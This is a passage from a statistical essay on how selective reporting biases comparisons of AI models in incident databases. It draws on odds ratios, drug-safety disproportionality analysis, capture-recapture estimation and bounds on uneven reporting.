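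The press can watch high-scoring models much more closely than others without biasing this estimate, as long as the extra attention raises reporting of both kinds of harm in the same proportion. This is a much weaker requirement than having harms reported at the same rate for every model.

Selective reporting changes most other measures of association. Self-harm makes up 20% of A's harms and 50% of B's, a ratio of 2.5. In the database, the shares are 71% and 91%, a ratio of 1.3. The ordinary correlation between model and kind of harm falls from 0.32 to 0.24. Didelez, Kreiner and Keiding (2010) explain in *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* that odds ratios, and quantities calculated from them, are the only measures of association that don't depend on how common each category is. An analyst who wants a number between −1 and 1 can use *Yule's Q*, which is (OR −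 1) / (OR + 1), where OR is the odds ratio. It is 0.6 for both the harms and the database records.

Small counts still make the odds ratio imprecise. With only 4, 10, 4 and 40 records, its 95% interval runs from about 0.85 to 19, so the data don't establish that the two models differ. Ten times as many records in the same proportions would narrow the interval to between about 2.5 and 6.5.

### What happens when the factors don't multiply

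Now suppose that a lawsuit triples the probability that a self-harm case involving model B is reported, from 20% to 60%, and changes nothing else. The database then holds 120 of these cases instead of 40, and the odds ratio rises from 4 to 12.

Jiang and Ding (2016), in *The Directions of Selection Bias*, give the general formula. In the notation of the example,

$$\text{OR}_{\text{reported}} = \text{OR}_{\text{true}} \times \frac{\pi_{Bs}\,\pi_{Ap}}{\pi_{Bp}\,\pi_{As}}$$

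The fraction measures the *interaction* between model and kind of harm, meaning how far their joint effect on reporting departs from the product of their separate effects. It is 1 under the product condition and 3 after the lawsuit.

The reported odds ratio can also be too low. If B's fame added one percentage point to both of A's reporting probabilities instead of doubling them, the database would contain 2% of B's privacy harms and 11% of its self-harm cases. The interaction would be 0.55 and the reported odds ratio 2.2. Jiang and Ding prove that the reported ratio is never too high if both factors push reporting in the same direction and their effects are additive.

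They apply this to a study of sudden infant death, which found an odds ratio of 1.42 for mothers who reported taking antibiotics during pregnancy. If antibiotic use and the baby's death both made a family more likely to enter the study, without reinforcing each other, the true ratio was at least 1.42. This reasoning requires only a rough idea of how selection works, but it doesn't apply when publicity about one model and one harm makes the two reinforce each other's effect on reporting.

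### The general condition

Epidemiologists have relied on odds ratios for decades because their samples are often deliberately unrepresentative. In a *case-control study*, they recruit people who have a disease and a much smaller fraction of those who don't, then compare the two groups' past exposure to some risk. They can't tell from this sample how common the disease is, but they can get the right odds ratio if exposure didn't affect the chance of being in the study among people with the same disease status.

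Didelez and colleagues illustrate this with a study of hormone replacement therapy and transient cerebral ischaemia, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. The odds of ischaemia were about 2.1 times as high for women taking oestrogen alone as for women who had never had the therapy, and 1.3 times as high for those on a combined treatment. The researchers chose healthy women of similar ages to the patients, so selection depended on age as well as disease. The odds ratio remains valid only if the analysis includes age.

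Their exact condition is that, within groups that share the same background characteristics, selection must be unrelated either to the exposure once the outcome is known, or to the outcome once the exposure is known. The example of models A and B seems to fail this condition, because both the model and the kind of harm affected reporting. *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology* adds only another field in which the condition can fail.

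The two results are compatible because Didelez and colleagues require the odds ratio to be the same among selected and unselected cases. In the example, it is 4 among the reported harms but about 3.6 among the unreported ones. An analyst of incident data needs only the odds ratio among the reported harms to be correct, and under the product condition it is. Some newer methods assume this condition. *Doubly Robust Proximal Causal Inference under Confounded Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2022), for example, assumes that a treatment doesn't change how strongly the outcome affects selection.

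*Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2011) uses diagrams whose arrows show which variables affect which. It proves which diagrams guarantee that the odds ratio can be recovered, however strong the effects are. There is no such guarantee when the model and the kind of harm both directly affect reporting, because the arrows don't show whether the two effects multiply.

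The theorem also shows when an extra measurement would help. In the 1970s, researchers suspected that studies had exaggerated the link between oestrogen and cancer of the womb lining. Oestrogen can cause bleeding, which prompts women to see a doctor, so women taking it were more likely to end up in the studies. If oestrogen affects selection only through bleeding, comparing women with the same bleeding status recovers the odds ratio. For AI models, the counterpart of bleeding might be a monitoring rule that applies to one product and makes its harms easier to notice.

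### How drug regulators use voluntary reports

Drug regulators apply this logic to records much like those in an incident database. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send regulators reports of suspected side effects, and nobody knows how many side effects go unreported. The US Food and Drug Administration's database received about 1.3 million reports in 2014, according to *Can Disproportionality Analysis of Post-marketing Case Reports be Used for Comparison* (Michel, Scosyrev and colleagues, 2017).

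The regulators count four groups of reports. Let $a$ be the number that link the drug to the reaction of interest, and $b$ the number that link it to any other reaction. Let $c$ and $d$ be the same two counts for all other drugs. The *reporting odds ratio* is

$$\text{ROR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d}$$

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual threshold for a closer look as at least three reports and a 95% interval wholly above 1. The comparison between models A and B would not meet this threshold at the true odds ratio of 4, but it would after the lawsuit, because the interval around the new odds ratio of 12 starts at about 2.6.

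An alarm starts an investigation in which specialists read the individual reports, check whether the reaction is already known, and look for other explanations. The method works best for serious reactions that are rare but often caused by drugs when they do occur, such as certain dangerous heart rhythms. It works less well for heart attacks and cancers, which are common among people who take no drugs.

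Researchers often draw stronger conclusions than this from the ratios. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 100 randomly chosen studies, many of which overstated the evidence that a drug had caused a reaction or used the ratios to compare the safety of different drugs.

### Do the ratios agree with clinical trials?

Randomised trials count side effects in everyone who takes part, so they offer a check on voluntary reports. *Adverse Drug Reaction Risk Measures* (Beau-Lejdstrom, Crook and colleagues, 2019) took 150 randomly chosen drugs and looked for systematic reviews with odds ratios to compare with those from voluntary reports. The comparison was possible for six drugs and 125 reactions. The correlation between the logarithms of the two sets of ratios was only 0.20.

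It varied greatly from drug to drug. The researchers' earlier poster, *Comparing Spontaneous Report Disproportionality Measures to Estimates of Adverse Events*, gives figures for four of them:

| Drug | Patients in the trials | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Roflumilast | 12,654 | 0.78 |
| Paliperidone | 4,782 | 0.16 |
| Bupropion | 1,100 | 0.71 |
| Cycloserine | 48 | −0.12 |

Trials with 48 patients can't measure rare side effects well, so the result for cycloserine means little. Chance is a weaker explanation for the paliperidone result, because those trials had thousands of patients. The researchers thought the good result for roflumilast could be due to chance.

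Some disagreement would remain even with perfect reporting, because the two ratios measure different things. A trial compares a drug with a placebo or another treatment. The reporting odds ratio compares a reaction's share of one drug's reports with its share of other drugs' reports. If a drug doubled the risk of every reaction, a trial could detect the increase, but all the drug's reporting odds ratios might be close to 1. Correlations within a single drug are therefore the fairer test, and they range from good to useless.

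A European study of 15 pairs of drugs and reactions had a more favourable result. It found a significant correlation between relative risks from formal studies and a similar ratio based on shares of reports. However, as *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* points out, the researchers had chosen reactions that regulators already accepted as real, which could have made agreement more likely. In their fitted line, a reporting ratio of 10 corresponded to a relative risk of only about 3.6.

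Cutroneo and colleagues describe the correlations in this literature as moderate to weak and advise against using the ratios in place of measured risk. Ratios from AI incident data would probably be no more reliable, because AI records often lack the model's version and coders disagree about the kind of harm. Drug reports at least include the drug's name and use a standard vocabulary for reactions.

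### Publicity about one product and one harm

The antipsychotic drug sertindole shows how badly the product condition can fail. The share of reports describing sudden death or fatal heart-rhythm problems was about ten times as large for sertindole as for similar drugs, and regulators suspended the drug. But sertindole was the only drug in its class for which doctors had to monitor patients' hearts, and a letter had warned them of the risk, so they were more likely to notice and report heart problems in patients taking it. After examining other data, regulators lifted the suspension almost three years later.

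The distortion came from attention to one reaction in patients taking one drug, and more general publicity would have caused less of it. If doctors had reported every side effect of sertindole more often, the extra reports would have cancelled out of the odds. If they had become more alert to heart problems in patients on any antipsychotic, the effect would have cancelled out of the ratio.

Attention to one drug can also increase reporting for similar drugs. After cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug, was withdrawn, doctors reported more cases of severe muscle breakdown for other drugs in its class. Comparisons within the class are safer if the extra attention is equal, but the gap in reporting between that class and other drugs widens. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend comparing the ratio before and after a warning, although they note that recent studies have found publicity less important for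 detecting signals than researchers once thought.

Jiao and colleagues describe a highly publicised case in which a 14-year-old died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. A family that has read about such a death may be quicker to check a child's phone for the same app, and a journalist who hears from them will already know about this kind of harm. The publicity doesn't make either of them more likely to notice that the app has leaked personal data. If self-harm then makes up a growing share of Character.AI's records, the product may have become worse in this respect, or people may have learned what to look for.

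An analyst could check whether the share jumped just after the first news stories, while the model stayed the same, which would suggest that publicity caused the increase. A gradual rise would be harder to interpret, since developers update their models and lawsuits can take months to appear.

### Which comparisons of AI models could work?

An analyst can't confirm the product condition from the records, which give only the true odds ratio multiplied by the interaction, and has to argue for it from how people discover harms. The reporting probability is the product of the chances at six stages, so the condition holds overall if it holds at each stage. A database's scope rules are unlikely to violate the condition if they treat all models alike. Detection and attribution are more likely to violate it, since some harms are easier to trace to some models than to others.

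The most promising comparisons involve similar products, used for similar purposes in the same months and countries, and harms that come to light in similar ways. For example, one could compare how often two general-purpose chatbots invent court citations and sources in consultants' reports. Both harms come to light when a reader looks up a reference and finds that it doesn't exist, whichever chatbot produced it. The condition would then fail only in cases such as lawyers being more willing than consultants to name one of the chatbots.

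Comparing open-weight models with models that run only on their developers' servers is riskier. Suppose that each group causes 1,000 frauds and 1,000 fake sexual images, and that the press reports 2% of the frauds and 6% of the images. Developers that run their own models can also detect fraud by their users, and they disclose another 2% of the frauds. The database then holds 20 frauds and 60 images for open-weight models, and 40 frauds and 60 images for the others. The ratio of sexual images to frauds appears twice as high for open-weight models, although both groups cause the same harms.

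Even if the condition holds within every year, it can fail across years. Suppose self-harm became more likely to be reported between 2024 and 2025, as the earlier estimates suggest, but privacy harms did not. A chatbot launched in 2025 would then seem more prone to self-harm incidents than one withdrawn at the end of 2024. Comparing models within the same year avoids this problem, as it does for incident counts.

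The choice of reference category also matters. Drug regulators usually compare a reaction with all others, so a surge in reports of one reaction can hide another. Suppose two generators, both producing images and text, each have 10 records of self-harm and 40 of other harms. If a scandal adds 160 records of deepfakes for one of them, its odds ratio for self-harm relative to the other generator falls from 1 to 0.2. Comparing self-harm with one harm whose reporting the scandal didn't affect would avoid this problem.

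Even an unbiased odds ratio may reflect a product's users more than its model. People in distress may prefer a companion app to a coding assistant, so self-harm would make up a larger share of the app's harms even if both products used the same model. Michel and colleagues describe the equivalent for drugs, where a reaction can dominate a drug's reports because the patients who take it were already prone to that problem.

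### A larger share of harm can go with less danger

The odds ratio of 4 doesn't show which model is more dangerous. If model B caused 20 privacy harms and 20 cases of self-harm instead of 200 of each, the ratio would still be 4, although B would cause far less of both than A. An improvement to a model can also raise the ratio. If B's developer prevented half of the 200 privacy harms and changed nothing else, the odds ratio for self-harm would double to 8.

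Michel and colleagues give a similar example in which every case of the reaction being studied gets reported. The reaction accounts for 15 of 100 reports about one drug and 5 of 100 about another. If patients took the first drug for a total of 5,000 years and the second for 1,000, the second is more dangerous, with 5 reactions per 1,000 patient-years compared with 3 for the first. Yet comparing the shares of reports makes the first drug look three times as bad as the second.

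Reading the ratio of shares as a comparison of risk requires three conditions. Patients on the two drugs must have the same underlying risk, doctors must report the same fraction of the reactions in question for both drugs, and the two drugs must generate the same number of reports of all kinds per year of treatment. For AI models, an analyst with good data on how much each model is used could check the third condition, but could also compare reported self-harm cases per use directly, without needing that condition. The direct comparison would still depend on whether people report the same fraction of each model's cases.

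## What can be said when the reporting rate is unknown?

Ranking AI models by their reported harms requires knowing what fraction of each model's harms people report, and nobody has that figure. Analysts can still try two methods that fall short of a full correction. They can use the overlap between incomplete lists of harms to estimate how many harms are missing from all of them. Or they can leave the reporting rate unknown, set a limit on how much it could differ between models, and check whether the result still holds within that limit.

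### Estimating the missing number from two lists

Ecologists count the fish in a lake by marking a first catch, releasing it, and seeing how many fish in a second catch carry marks. The same method, *capture–recapture*, works on lists. Suppose one database holds 1,000 incidents and another holds 600, with 300 in common. The first database contains half of the second one's incidents. If being in the second makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be in the first, then the first contains half of all incidents, and there must be 2,000:

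$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{1000 \times 600}{300} = 2000$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the number of incidents they share. Together the lists hold 1,300 different incidents, so 700 are missing from both. A standard 95% interval for the total runs from about 1,865 to 2,130.

Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, applied a more elaborate version to deaths at sea. The Missing Migrants Project, run by the International Organization for Migration, had recorded 1,562 deadly incidents and 25,712 deaths on this route between 2014 and 2025. Zens and Sigman sorted the sources named in each record into four lists: international organisations, governments, charities and the media. From the overlaps between the lists, they estimated that the true totals were 2,170 to 2,952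 incidents and 31,922 to 41,413 deaths.

Their model also estimates how many people died in each missing incident, so it is relevant to the severity correlation. The project had recorded 53% to 72% of the incidents but 62% to 81% of the deaths, because larger disasters were more likely to be reported.

### Why news databases overlap too much

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on contributors and the OECD's monitor (AIM) relies on software, but both depend mainly on the press. Mengesha and colleagues think the two databases' sources probably overlap substantially. If so, a story that many newspapers carry is likely to reach both databases, while one that a single local paper carries may reach neither.

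Suppose 4,000 incidents have appeared in the news, 400 of them prominent and 3,600 obscure. The first database includes all of the prominent ones and a sixth of the obscure ones, for a total of 1,000. The second includes 60% of the prominent ones and a tenth of the obscure ones, for a total of 600. They share 240 prominent incidents and about 60 obscure ones, or about 300. The two totals and the overlap are the same as before, so the formula again gives 2,000, half the true total. The interval of 1,865 to 2,130 is far below 4,000 because it allows only for chance.

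An analyst who could tell prominent incidents from obscure ones could fix this by applying the formula to each group separately, which gives 400 and 3,600. Zens and Sigman expected a similar problem, since journalists often work from government press releases. Their model uses the overlaps among the four lists to infer hidden groups of incidents with different chances of appearing on each list. Two lists provide only three counts (first only, second only and both), which are too few to reveal such groups.

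Even with more lists of incidents, analysts must assume something about how the lists depend on one another to estimate how many incidents are missing from all of them. With three lists, they can count the incidents in each of the seven possible combinations of lists, but not those on no list. Without such an assumption, any number of unlisted incidents is compatible with the seven counts.

Harms that could never make the news are a more serious problem. If a biased credit model also turned down 50,000 borrowers who never suspected the bias, neither database could have recorded them. The lists would still hold 1,000 and 600 incidents with 300 in common, and the estimate would still be 2,000. At best, capture–recapture on two news databases estimates the number of AI harms in the news.

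An analyst could instead copy Zens and Sigman and split one database by source, treating the AIID's press articles, court filings and academic papers as separate lists. But all three lists would come from one organisation. Zens and Sigman warn that database staff who learned of a shipwreck from the UN may not have recorded a newspaper report of it. Likewise, an AIID contributor who already has a news story may not look for the court filing. This makes the overlap between lists too small and the estimate too high. Lawsuits that generate news coverage have the opposite effect, and the analyst would not know which error was larger.

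### Matching the records

The formula also depends on knowing which records describe the same event. If the analyst misses 60 of the 300 shared incidents, the estimate rises from 2,000 to 2,500. If the analyst finds all 300 but also wrongly matches 60 pairs of unrelated records, the estimate falls to 1,667.

Allmendinger and colleagues had to solve this problem when they merged the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. They first joined records that shared an AIID number or a link to the same article. They then grouped records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, and used a language model to decide which ones described the same incident. They instructed the model to keep records apart when unsure, because wrongly merging two records erases an incident, which is worse than leaving a duplicate. That rule is sensible for building a collection, but in capture–recapture it would raise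 the estimate.

The merged collection has 2,872 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC, and another 6,129 that come only from AIM. If half of the 2,872 were also in AIM, the formula would give 6,129 incidents missing from all three databases. If only a quarter were, it would give 18,387. Differences in scope also affect the estimate. AIM files near harms as hazards, so an analyst who compared only incidents would count the AIID's near harms as missing from AIM.

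Errors of this kind can be invisible in the results. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested capture–recapture on AI agents' actions whose true number was known. Three logs recorded the actions, and Theodoro simulated the loss of some entries. A 95% interval should contain the true number about 95% of the time. When Theodoro matched entries by an exact identifier, the intervals did so 94.8% of the time for one set of tasks and 94.6% for another. When Theodoro matched them by what the action had done, the figures fell to 89.3% and 40.1%.

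Uneven loss made the intervals even less reliable. Theodoro went back to exact matching but made entries more likely to disappear if they concerned actions that one of the logs could not record. With a tenth more loss for those actions, the intervals contained the true number 64.7% of the time, and with a fifth more, 18.7%. The intervals were barely wider than before, and nothing else in the output indicated a problem. Theodoro could discover the failure only by comparing the estimates with the true count, which nobody has for AI harms.

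### A separate total for each kind of model

A correct total, like a correct overall reporting rate, would not correct a correlation. The analyst has to estimate the missing number separately at each level of the model property $x$. Here are the 1,000 and 600 incidents again, divided between models with closed and open weights:

| | Closed weights | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| First database | 600 | 400 |
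| Second database | 400 | 200 |
| In both | 240 | 60 |
| Different incidents recorded | 760 | 540 |
| Estimated total | 1,000 | 1,333 |

Open-weight models have 29% fewer recorded incidents than closed ones, but an estimated 33% more when unrecorded incidents are included, because the two lists overlap less for open-weight models. Applying the single estimate of 2,000 to both groups would have hidden this.

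The comparison can be right even if the separate totals are wrong. If prominent stories made both estimates half the true totals, the ratio between them would still be 1.33. The ratio is wrong if the lists depend on each other more strongly for one kind of model. This could easily happen with closed models, because they tend to come from famous companies whose biggest failures are widely covered. Their total would then be too low by a larger factor, and open-weight models would look worse by comparison than they are.

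Estimating a total for each model also requires far more records than most models have. Suppose a chatbot has 20 incidents in one database and 12 in another, with 6 appearing in both. The small-count version of the formula gives a total of about 38, with a 95% interval of roughly 23 to 53. The databases already contain 26 different incidents, so the estimate adds little except an uncertain upper limit.

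### Limiting how uneven reporting could be

The second approach doesn't try to count the missing harms. For two models with equal use,

$$\text{reported ratio} = \text{true ratio} \times \frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1}$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the two reporting probabilities. If neither is more than $k$ times the other, then

$$\frac{\text{reported ratio}}{k} \;\le\; \text{true ratio} \;\le\; \text{reported ratio} \times k$$

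The analyst doesn't need to know either reporting rate, because $k$ depends only on their ratio. A $k$ of 2 covers rates of 1% and 2% as well as rates of 40% and 80%.

In the earlier example of two equally used chatbots, the one with the higher safety score had 1.22 times as many expected records. The table applies several limits to that ratio and to a reported ratio of 5.

| Limit on uneven reporting ($k$) | True ratio if 1.22 is reported | True ratio if 5 is reported |
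|---|---|---|
| 1.14 | 1.07 to 1.39 | 4.4 to 5.7 |
| 1.33 | 0.92 to 1.62 | 3.8 to 6.7 |
| 2 | 0.61 to 2.44 | 2.5 to 10 |
| 3.6 | 0.34 to 4.4 | 1.4 to 18 |
| 10 | 0.12 to 12 | 0.5 to 50 |

The first two limits are the differences in reporting suggested by the studies of mobile phones and violence. The limit of 3.6 is the largest change in reporting implied by the comparison of chatbots and self-harm. A reported ratio of 1.22 doesn't show which chatbot is more harmful unless harms from both were almost equally likely to be reported. In the example, the true ratio was 0.74, and the second chatbot's harms were 1.65 times as likely to be reported. With a reported ratio of 5, the true ratio would still be above 1 even if reporting differed by a factor of 3.6.

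This does not yet include chance error. If the ratio of 5 came from 50 records for one chatbot and 10 for the other, its 95% interval would be about 2.5 to 9.9. A $k$ of 2 widens that range to between 1.3 and 20. The result could then withstand up to about a 2.5-fold difference in reporting, instead of a 5-fold one.

Knowing which model the press watches more closely removes half of the range. If the chatbot with five times as many records is the more closely watched one, and its harms are up to 3.6 times as likely to be reported, the true ratio of harms is between 1.4 and 5. If it is the less closely watched one, the true ratio is at least 5. A high count for an obscure model is therefore better evidence of danger than the same count for a famous one.

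The same calculation works for a property with many values. If each extra unit of $x$ changes the reporting probability by at most a factor of $k$, the true slope $\beta$ is within $\log k$ of the reported one. With a reported slope of 0.2 and a $k$ of 2, $\beta$ is between −0.49 and 0.89. For the type association, $k$ limits the interaction in reporting between model and kind of harm. In the earlier example, where a lawsuit raised the odds ratio from 4 to 12, a $k$ of 3 gives a range of 4 to 36, which just includes the true value of 4.

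The choice of $k$ is the weak point, because the records contain no information about it. An analyst might defend a $k$ of 2 for two well-known chatbots in the same country and year, but would struggle to defend that value for a chatbot and an open-weight model that strangers run on their own computers. The safest way to present a result is to give the value of $k$ at which its direction is no longer certain. This value is the reported ratio, or the end of its 95% interval nearer to 1. Readers can then judge whether reporting could be that uneven.

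### Bounds that assume nothing about reporting

The economist Charles Manski developed a stricter approach, which assumes nothing about the missing cases and bounds the answer by giving them their most extreme possible values. Suppose a fraction $\pi$ of a model's harms is reported, and a share $p$ of those reported are grave. The true share of grave harms among all harms then lies between $\pi p$, if none of the unreported harms were grave, and $\pi p + (1-\pi)$, if all of them were.

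The width of this range is $1-\pi$, the share of harms that nobody reported. If half of the recorded harms are grave, a reporting rate of 90% puts the true share of grave harms between 45% and 55%, which is narrow enough to be useful. A rate of 3% puts it between 1.5% and 98.5%.

The uncertainty is even greater when comparing two models. Suppose 3% of each model's harms are reported, and that a fifth of the first model's reported harms are grave, compared with half of the second's. The second model's true share of grave harms could be anywhere from 96 percentage points lower than the first's to 98 points higher. The correlation between the model property and how grave the harms are could therefore be close to −1 or close to 1.

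More records at the same reporting rates would not help. Worst-case bounds can show which model has the larger share of grave harms only if the two models' reporting rates add up to more than 100%. Otherwise, the unreported harms could reverse the ranking, even if every recorded harm from one model were grave and every one from the other minor. If severity is measured in money with no upper limit, average severity has no upper bound unless every harm is reported.

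Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, faced a similar problem early in the pandemic, when most people had not taken a test. They combined assumptions about the infection rate among untested people and the accuracy of the tests with data from Illinois, New York and Italy. They concluded that infection might be much more common than reported, and that the share of infected Italians who died was substantially lower than reported. They knew how many people could be infected, but an analyst of AI harms doesn't know the number of unreported cases, so even $\pi$ in the formula is a guess.

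The records set a minimum for the number of harms, and Mengesha and colleagues use them that way. In their study of chatbots and self-harm, the records implied at least 10,014 harms in 2025, while they estimated about 4 million. A minimum that far below the estimate hardly constrains it, and they acknowledge that this is typical at current levels of reporting.

### A proposal to use bounds on AI incidents

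Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose applying Manski's bounds to incident databases to study whether a failure is more likely to cause harm when an AI system acts with less human oversight. They recognise that the AI Incident Database over-represents highly visible events. They say that the range for the true effect widens as the share of unreported incidents grows, but they don't calculate that range.

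The range of possible true ratios would be wide. For example, two equally used groups of systems, one highly automated and one closely supervised, might have 30 and 10 recorded harms. That ratio of 3 is the smallest effect that Srivastava and Sah want a study to be able to detect. If 3% of all harms were reported, there were about 1,333 harms, of which 1,293 went unreported. If all of these came from supervised systems, the true ratio would be 0.02. If they all came from automated systems, it would be 132. The lower limit would stay above 1 only if people had reported more than two-thirds of all harms.

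These extremes are implausible because they require every unreported harm to have come from one group. But to rule them out, we have to assume a limit on how much the reporting rates could differ, which is $k$. With a $k$ of 2, the same data imply a true ratio between 1.5 and 6, before allowing for chance.

Srivastava and Sah also propose reporting an *E-value*, which epidemiologists use to judge whether an unmeasured *confounder* could explain a result. A confounder is something that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. For instance, firms in riskier industries might automate more and also suffer more harm. For an observed risk ratio $R$ above 1, the E-value is

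$$R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}$$

To fully explain a ratio of 3, a confounder related equally strongly to automation and to harm would have to be associated with each by a risk ratio of at least about 5.4. A weaker association with one would require a stronger association with the other.

This is useful, but uneven reporting is a different problem. It affects which harms an analyst sees, not whether firms automate or cause harm. If automated systems' harms were three times as likely to be reported as other systems' harms, that alone would produce a ratio of 3 between equally harmful systems. Reading the E-value of 5.4 as protection against selective reporting would therefore make the result seem much sturdier than it is.

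### Bounds designed for selection bias

Smith and VanderWeele (2019), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, derived separate bounds for results from selected samples. They assume that an unmeasured factor is related to both selection and the outcome, and ask how strong those relationships would have to be to account for the observed result.

One example is a Brazilian study of Zika virus and microcephaly, a condition in which babies are born with unusually small heads. The study found an odds ratio of 73.1, but it left out pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. Access to medical care might have affected both which pregnancies were missing and the risk of microcephaly.

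The calculation uses two numbers for infected women and two for uninfected women. The first, $a$, is how much the factor could change the risk of the outcome. The second, $b$, is how much the factor's frequency could differ between the included and missing cases. Each group contributes

$$\frac{a \times b}{a + b - 1}$$

Smith and VanderWeele supposed that access to care could change the risk of microcephaly twofold among both infected and uninfected women, and that the frequency of access could differ by a factor of 1.7 in the first group and 1.5 in the second. These assumptions give factors of 1.26 for infected women and 1.20 for uninfected women. Their product, 1.51, is the most this kind of selection could have inflated the result. Dividing the result, 73.1, by 1.51 leaves 48.4, which is still a very large effect.

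They also provide a single summary figure. If all four numbers are equal, selection can explain the whole of an observed ratio $R$ only if each is at least

$$\sqrt{R} + \sqrt{R-\sqrt{R}}$$

For the Zika study, this value is 16.6, which is implausibly large. It is 3.9 for a ratio of 5, 2.9 for a ratio of 3, and 1.4 for a ratio of 1.22.

For AI incidents, these bounds suit questions about the severity or kind of harm, because the records contain both outcomes being compared, such as grave and minor harms. They don't directly apply to how often harm occurs, because the records contain no harmless uses. The limit $k$ is better for that question.

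A simpler version of the bound treats being reported as the factor itself and assumes that, for both models, reported harms are at least as likely to be grave as unreported ones, which is usually reasonable. Selection can then inflate the ratio by no more than the share of reported harms that are grave divided by the share of unreported harms that are grave, both taken from the model that looks worse.

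The famous and obscure chatbots in the opening example were equally dangerous, so the true ratio between them is 1. In the database, the obscure chatbot's harms were 2.5 times as likely to be grave as the famous one's. Half of the obscure chatbot's reported harms were grave, compared with an eighth of its unreported ones, so the gap is a factor of 4. Dividing 2.5 by 4 gives a lower limit of about 0.6, so the bound allows for the true ratio.

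An analyst with only the database would have to guess that gap of 4, because it depends on harms that nobody reported. *SelectionBias* (2023), which presents software for calculating this and other bounds, acknowledges that the required numbers can be hard to specify, especially when many variables affect selection. If a tenth of the patients drop out of a medical study, the researchers may still know a good deal about them. But when a database misses nearly all harms, a fourfold gap between reported and unreported harms is quite plausible, so a ratio of 3 or 5 is much less reassuring than it would be in medicine.

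The E-value formula reappears in Smith and VanderWeele's paper with a different meaning. It applies if the unmeasured factor is separate from reporting and the analyst again assumes that, for both models, reported harms are more likely to be severe. A ratio of 3 would then require the factor to have associations of 5.4 with both severity and reporting, among harms from the model that looks worse. The formula also applies when the analyst only wants to know what caused the differences among reported harms. In either case, Srivastava and Sah's figure could be used for the severity of harms, but not for their frequency.

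All these bounds assume that the records are accurate. *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds (2020)* extends them to cover selection, confounding and misclassified outcomes together. An analysis of AI incidents may well need to account for all three, since better-known models can differ from others in how often their incidents are reported, who uses them and how severity is rated.

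## What further records would make a correction possible?

Every bound on the true ratio between two models depends on a guess about how unevenly people report harm. Four kinds of record could replace parts of that guess with measurements: figures on how much each model is used, the name of the model in every incident report, audits that find harms whether or not anyone reported them, and a complete register of some type of harm.

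Usage figures are the easiest records to collect but would help the least. With them, researchers could remove the effect of use from incident counts, but could still estimate only the sum of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, the slopes for harm and reporting.

Records that don't name the model drop out of any analysis of model properties, so naming the model is in effect a seventh stage of the reporting filter. The two equally used chatbots have 20 and 24 records. If half of the first chatbot's records and three-quarters of the second's give the model version, the analyst can use only 10 and 18, and the second chatbot looks 80% worse instead of 20% worse. A compulsory version field would prevent this. Srivastava and Sah point out a similar gap for their own question, since most classification schemes for AI incidents have no field for how much human oversight a system had.

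A register would list every harm of one type, such as every crash of a self-driving car. An analyst could combine it with exposure figures to calculate harm rates directly. Matching it to an incident database would also show what share of each model's harms the database contains, as matching with military records did for attacks in Afghanistan. Even if the register gave only the model and date of each harm, and severity was known only for the reported ones, it would turn the database from a truncated sample into a censored one. It would supply the rows for unreported harms that Heckman's model requires, and the spread of the model property across all harms that the range-restriction formulas require.

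### Auditing a sample of use

Where no register exists, researchers can check a sample. In *two-phase sampling*, they collect easily obtained information on many cases and then examine a random subset closely. For a chatbot, the first phase uses the developer's log of conversations and the public database of incidents. Reviewers then read a random sample of conversations, note the harms, and check whether each is in the database. The share found there estimates the reporting probability, $\pi$. Repeating this for models with different values of $x$ shows how $\pi$ changes with $x$, and dividing each model's count of reported incidents by its own $\pi$ estimates its total harms.

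If audits of the two chatbots find reporting rates of 2% and 3.3%, the estimates are

$$\frac{20}{0.02} = 1000 \qquad\qquad \frac{24}{0.033} \approx 727$$

The second chatbot had 20% more records but caused about 27% fewer harms.

Because the audited rates are small, small errors in them have large effects on the estimated totals. If each rate could be wrong by half a percentage point, the first chatbot's total could be anywhere from 800 to 1,333 harms, and the second's from 632 to 857. The second could have caused less than half as many harms as the first, or 7% more.

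The chance error in the ratio of the two estimates has a simple approximate formula. Let $N_1$ and $N_2$ be the numbers of records, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ the numbers of audited harms that are also in the database. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_1}+\frac{1}{N_2}+\frac{1-\pi_1}{m_1}+\frac{1-\pi_2}{m_2}}$$

With 20 and 24 records, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.4 to 1.3 even if the reporting rates are known exactly. Fifty times as many records would nearly eliminate that source of error, but the precision of the audits used to estimate the reporting rates would then matter more. If each audit found 1,000 harms, only about 20 and 33 of them would be in the database, and the interval would still run from about 0.4 to 1.3.

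Audits that large would make the database unnecessary for this comparison. If reviewers checked the same amount of use for both chatbots, they could compare the number of harms they found in each. Finding 100 from the first and 74 from the second would be just enough to show a difference. To get the same precision by dividing the number of reports by the audited reporting rate for each chatbot, they would have to find about 4,100 and 3,000 harms.

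Audited reporting rates are most useful when they also apply to something nobody has audited, such as other months, similar models or other kinds of harm. Reports also remain valuable for rare harms. If a chatbot contributes to a death once in ten million conversations, an audit of one million conversations will probably find no such deaths.

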